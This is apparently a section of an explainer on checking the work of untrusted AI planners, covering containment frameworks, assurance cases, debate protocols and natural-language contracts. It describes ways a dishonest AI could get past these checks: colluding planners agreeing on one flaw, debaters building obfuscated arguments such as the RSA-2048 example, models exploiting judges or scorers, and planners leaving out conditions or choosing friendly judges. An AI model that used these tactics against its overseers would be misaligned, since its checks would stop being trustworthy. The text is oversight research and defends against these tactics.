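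All of this depends on the planners having different aims. If they all want the same flaw, then $h = m$ and every draw in the lottery is bad. They don't need to communicate to choose the same flaw. A commenter on Christiano's scheme suggested that sufficiently similar AIs would converge on the same harmful output. Ten copies of one model should therefore count as one planner, and different models trained on similar data may not be fully independent. Even different aims help only if at least one planner is honest, or if the hostile ones would rather expose one another than cooperate.

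### Limiting what the AI can do while it works

A planner that acts in the world, for example by reading files or calling other programs, can do harm before anyone sees its plan. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, proved that PocketFlow, a small software framework for running AI agents, enforces a fixed policy whatever the AI does. Under this policy, the AI can read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof models the AI as a procedure that may return any action, so the result doesn't depend on how capable or hostile the AI is.

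The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework, and it leaves the AI free to choose among permitted ones. Its strength depends on how narrow that choice is. PocketFlow's interface, as Moon and Varshney describe it, has four kinds of action. If a framework also lets the AI run any command on the computer, the proof guarantees very little.

### Uniqueness against usefulness

Requiring a single result does little harm when any correct result will do. A company that needs its customers sorted by postcode loses nothing by asking for a stable sort. For a task such as designing a bridge, however, people want the planner to find something better than they could have described. The first valid design in alphabetical order would be unique, but there is no reason to expect it to be good. The cheapest valid design would be more useful, but it might be ugly or hard to repair if the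 specification didn't mention those things.

Letting people choose among designs the planner presents reduces its freedom less than it seems to. Suppose $2^{30}$ designs meet the specification, and the planner presents eight of them. Singling out one design takes 30 bits, and people supply only 3 of them by choosing among the eight. They can supply one more bit with each added requirement that rules out half of the remaining designs. But they have to know what to ask for, and a badly chosen requirement may exclude the best designs.

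People can specify the details that don't matter to them, such as the names in a program or the time of delivery, without making the result worse. They wanted a capable planner to make the remaining choices, such as the shape and materials of a bridge. For those choices, a rule strict enough to prevent the planner from steering the outcome would also prevent it from using what it knows.

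## What if the entailment cannot be proved formally?

People who commission a bridge may want it to be attractive, but nobody knows how to state that requirement in Lean. Many other valuable goals have the same problem. Suppose the company with the customer list wants to write a letter explaining a price increase in a way its customers will understand. A planner can still split the task, and somebody still has to argue that the subtasks are enough. But the argument is in ordinary language, so a proof checker can't check it.

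### Assurance cases

Engineers face this problem when they have to show that a system such as a train is safe. They present their argument as an assurance case, a tree with the main claim at the top, subclaims below it and evidence at the bottom. The justification for inferring a claim from its subclaims takes the place of the composition proof. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), confidence in a claim depends on this justification and on confidence in each subclaim.

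A planner might offer three subclaims for the claim that customers will understand the letter: it states the new price and the starting date, it uses only common words, and test readers could explain it afterwards. These support the claim but don't entail it. For example, some customers may not read English.

Bloomfield and Rushby call such a step inductive in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want engineers to make every step deductive, so that the subclaims entail the claim. This often requires a side claim, such as "nothing else would prevent a customer from understanding the letter". The step is then valid, and the fact that some customers don't read English becomes an objection to the side claim. While a step is unfinished, engineers can use "something missing here" as the side claim, much as Lean users write `sorry`.

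A planner can make any set of subclaims sufficient by adding the side claim "if these hold, so does the main claim", just as adding the subtask "establish that $X$ implies $S$" completes any formal split. The difficulty then moves to the added statement. A worker would have to prove the subtask in Lean, whereas people have to judge whether the side claim in an assurance case is true.

They also have to judge whether the evidence supports the lowest claims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence $e$ would be if the claim $c$ were true, and how likely if it were false. One measure of its weight is

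$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \lnot c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \lnot c)}$$

Suppose the test readers would pass with probability 0.9 if the letter were clear and 0.3 if it weren't. The weight is then 0.5. If the readers are employees who already know about the price rise, they might pass with probability 0.9 whether or not the letter is clear, and the weight is then 0. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers into the formula, but find the comparison useful even with rough estimates such as "high" and "low".

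Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to reject part of the case. Some show that the evidence is too weak, and others are evidence that a claim is false. A separate team can also build a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case once reviewers have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard depends on reviewers thinking of the right doubts, whereas a composition proof covers all possible results, including those nobody thought of.

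Small doubts also accumulate. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the main claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim. With 20 claims at 95% each, confidence in the main claim is 36%, and even at 99% each it is 82%. More elaborate calculations may not help. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases, which found that all 12 could give implausible results.

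### Debate and obfuscated arguments

A large project may involve more claims than people can review. Debate is a way for people to reach a verdict after looking at only a few of them. One AI defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. A second AI attacks one of these, the first AI splits that one further, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent objects to the value one function returns, then to a library the function uses, and finally to the claim that the company runs the documented version of that library. A person can check this last claim without understanding the program.

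This works only if the opponent can find a false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call a plan that prevents this an obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could choose some number $X$ and argue that RSA-2048 is prime because:

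- it has no prime factor below $X$;
- it has no prime factor above $X$, apart from itself.

The split is logically valid, so it would pass a composition check. Since the conclusion is false, at least one subclaim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater may not know either. If it splits the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and keeps splitting each range into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million final claims, exactly one of which is false.

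Such a plan is harmless when people require a formal proof of every subtask. In a debate, however, people judge only the few claims that the debaters reach, and these will almost certainly be true.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to construct an obfuscated argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

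In their method, the debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim and repeats the process. After ten repetitions, a wrong answer would rest on about five false subclaims, and the debater needn't know which ones are false.

Honest arguments can also be long, and a single error can invalidate them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to fail only when it has many flaws.

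### Prover-estimator debate

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the first AI, called the prover, still splits the claim. The second, called the estimator, only gives probabilities for the possible answers and no longer has to find the false subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person's verdict replaces the estimate.

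If $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability that the current claim is true, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$\rho^{-k} \cdot a \cdot (z - \hat p)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the prover called $\hat p$ too low, −1 if it called it too high and 0 if it accepted it. $z$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. A random draw from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims determines $z$, except at the end, when the person determines it. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rounds count down to 0, so later rewards are larger when $\rho$ is above 1.

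Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one, which gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and calls its probability too low, its average gain, leaving out the factor $\rho^{-k}$, is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9) + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9) = 0$$

The prover gains nothing from obfuscation, because it can't point to an estimate that is clearly wrong.

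The cost is that the estimator can also cast doubt on a long honest argument, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the honest prover's split is stable. A split is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the answer to the whole changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a debate with $d$ levels of splitting, their theorem has two parts:

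$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{an honest prover can ensure:}\quad & \text{expected payoff} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}\\
\text{against any prover, some estimator ensures:}\quad & \text{average payoff} \le \frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line assumes that the split is stable and that the prover can answer every subclaim. The second line holds without either assumption, so a prover can't gain from an unstable split or from subclaims that nobody can answer. The small error $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. A prover that often gives wrong answers therefore earns less than an honest one with a stable split.

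The guarantee is much weaker than a composition proof. It holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any one project may be wrong. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the construction uses the true answers, so one has to be found some other way during training. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

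### When every subtask has to succeed

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question. In its protocol, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Its opponent computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those statements. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, so it never has to know which subclaim is false.

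With $d$ levels, one debate exposes a false main claim with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, and repeating the debate raises that probability. Li and colleagues also prove that any method that learns about the final claims only by asking people for verdicts needs, in general, at least roughly $\rho^d$ questions.

The table applies their definition to splits into 99 subclaims, with the same kind of split at each of three levels:

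| When the claim is true | What the prover says | Sensitivity | Guaranteed chance that one debate exposes a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subclaims are true | all 99 are true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |
| Most subclaims are true | 50 are true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Most subclaims are true | 66 are true | about 3.9 | about 1 in 59 |
| Most subclaims are true | all 99 are true | about 2 | about 1 in 8 |

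In most decompositions that people can prove formally, the whole result depends on every contract. For these, debate guarantees no more than picking one of the final claims at random does. A planner can make debate more useful by building in redundancy. For example, it could propose that the letter counts as clear if most of 99 test readers understand it, so that a few wrong reports about readers don't change the conclusion.

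### Experiments with debate

AI systems may not learn the strategies in these theorems. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), language models trained in prover-estimator debate learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour.

Ordinary debate has had more success. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% of the time after. When a single AI argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

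Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so even after a debate these judges are a weak substitute for a proof checker. The debates were short, though, with three turns of about 100 words for each side. Groups of people who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped an AI judge more than hearing only one side did, but only if the judge was capable enough.

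Debate can also improve training. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as the first evidence that training with debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in another AI's scoring, but they also cite an experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Contracts in ordinary language

Another approach keeps the structure of a composition proof but has a language model write the contracts in ordinary language and check them. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) describes NLForge, a system that does this for C and C++ programs. It looks for memory errors, such as using memory after it has been freed, as well as memory leaks and integer overflows.

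NLForge starts with the functions that call no others. For each function, the model describes what memory the function allocates, frees and initialises, and what its callers must ensure, for example that "p must not have been previously freed". When the model checks a function, NLForge gives it these descriptions of the called functions, but not their code.

Li and Song tested the system on tasks from a software verification competition. For comparison, they gave the same models each whole program at once:

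| Model | Errors missed, whole program | Errors missed, NLForge | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, NLForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 6 | 267 | 307 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 218 | 97 | 106 | 277 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 65 | 113 | 490 | 364 |
| Total | 301 | 216 | 863 | 948 |

Splitting the programs led to 85 fewer missed errors and 85 more false alarms, so the total number of wrong verdicts stayed the same. That is still an improvement if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. The benefit also varied, and Gemini missed more errors with NLForge than without it.

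In a larger comparison with conventional verifiers, NLForge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 2,786 tasks, missed 4 errors and raised 354 false alarms. One of the conventional verifiers, CPAchecker, made no mistakes but left 247 tasks undecided. A composition check in ordinary language always produces an answer, while a formal verifier may leave the question undecided. An undecided result is safer than a wrong answer when people will rely on the result as a guarantee.

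Li and Song trace the risk to the descriptions. If a description omits a condition or makes too general a claim, every function that relies on it can inherit the mistake. In a formal plan, a contract that is too weak makes a proof fail, but here the only safeguard is the model's own reading of a description it wrote itself. An untrusted planner could also leave out a condition deliberately.

Vague wording adds to the problem. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example "the list should be sorted before merging", which no program can evaluate as written. A formal merge contract must also state the sort key and whether the order is ascending or descending.

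### Dividing a project

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the less precise ones. A planner can combine the two kinds in one theorem by treating each informal claim as a hypothesis. Suppose the company wants its longest-standing customers to get their letters first, and wants everyone to understand the letter:

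```lean
theorem mailing_ok
    (InOrder LongestFirst Clear Goal : Prop)
    (hNumbers : InOrder → LongestFirst)
    (hEnough : LongestFirst ∧ Clear → Goal)
    (hOrder : InOrder) (hClear : Clear) : Goal :=
  hEnough ⟨hNumbers hOrder, hClear⟩
```

In practice, `InOrder` would be the formal specification of the sorted list. Lean knows nothing about `LongestFirst`, `Clear` and `Goal` except their names, so people have to decide what they mean and whether the hypotheses about them are true:

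| Hypothesis | Meaning | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| `hOrder` | The list is in order of account number | The proof checker |
| `hNumbers` | Account numbers follow the order in which customers joined | Somebody who checks the company's records |
| `hClear` | Customers will understand the letter | Test readers, or people who judge a debate |
| `hEnough` | The company wants nothing else from the mailing | The company |

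People have to read and judge every informal claim, because each one stays in the theorem as a hypothesis. They don't have to read the formal contracts for the sorting part, however many there are.

People can make part of an informal claim formally checkable. They might replace "the letter is clear" with "at least 90 of 100 test readers answer all five questions correctly", which a program can check from the readers' answers. Somebody still has to judge whether passing this test means the letter is clear. The verifier in *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) likewise can't prove that a generated contract fully expresses the original request.

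The planner shouldn't choose the test readers or the judges, because it could pick people who are likely to approve its work. A separate team can look for reasons the letter might fail, but only the company can settle `hEnough`, because it concerns what the company wants.
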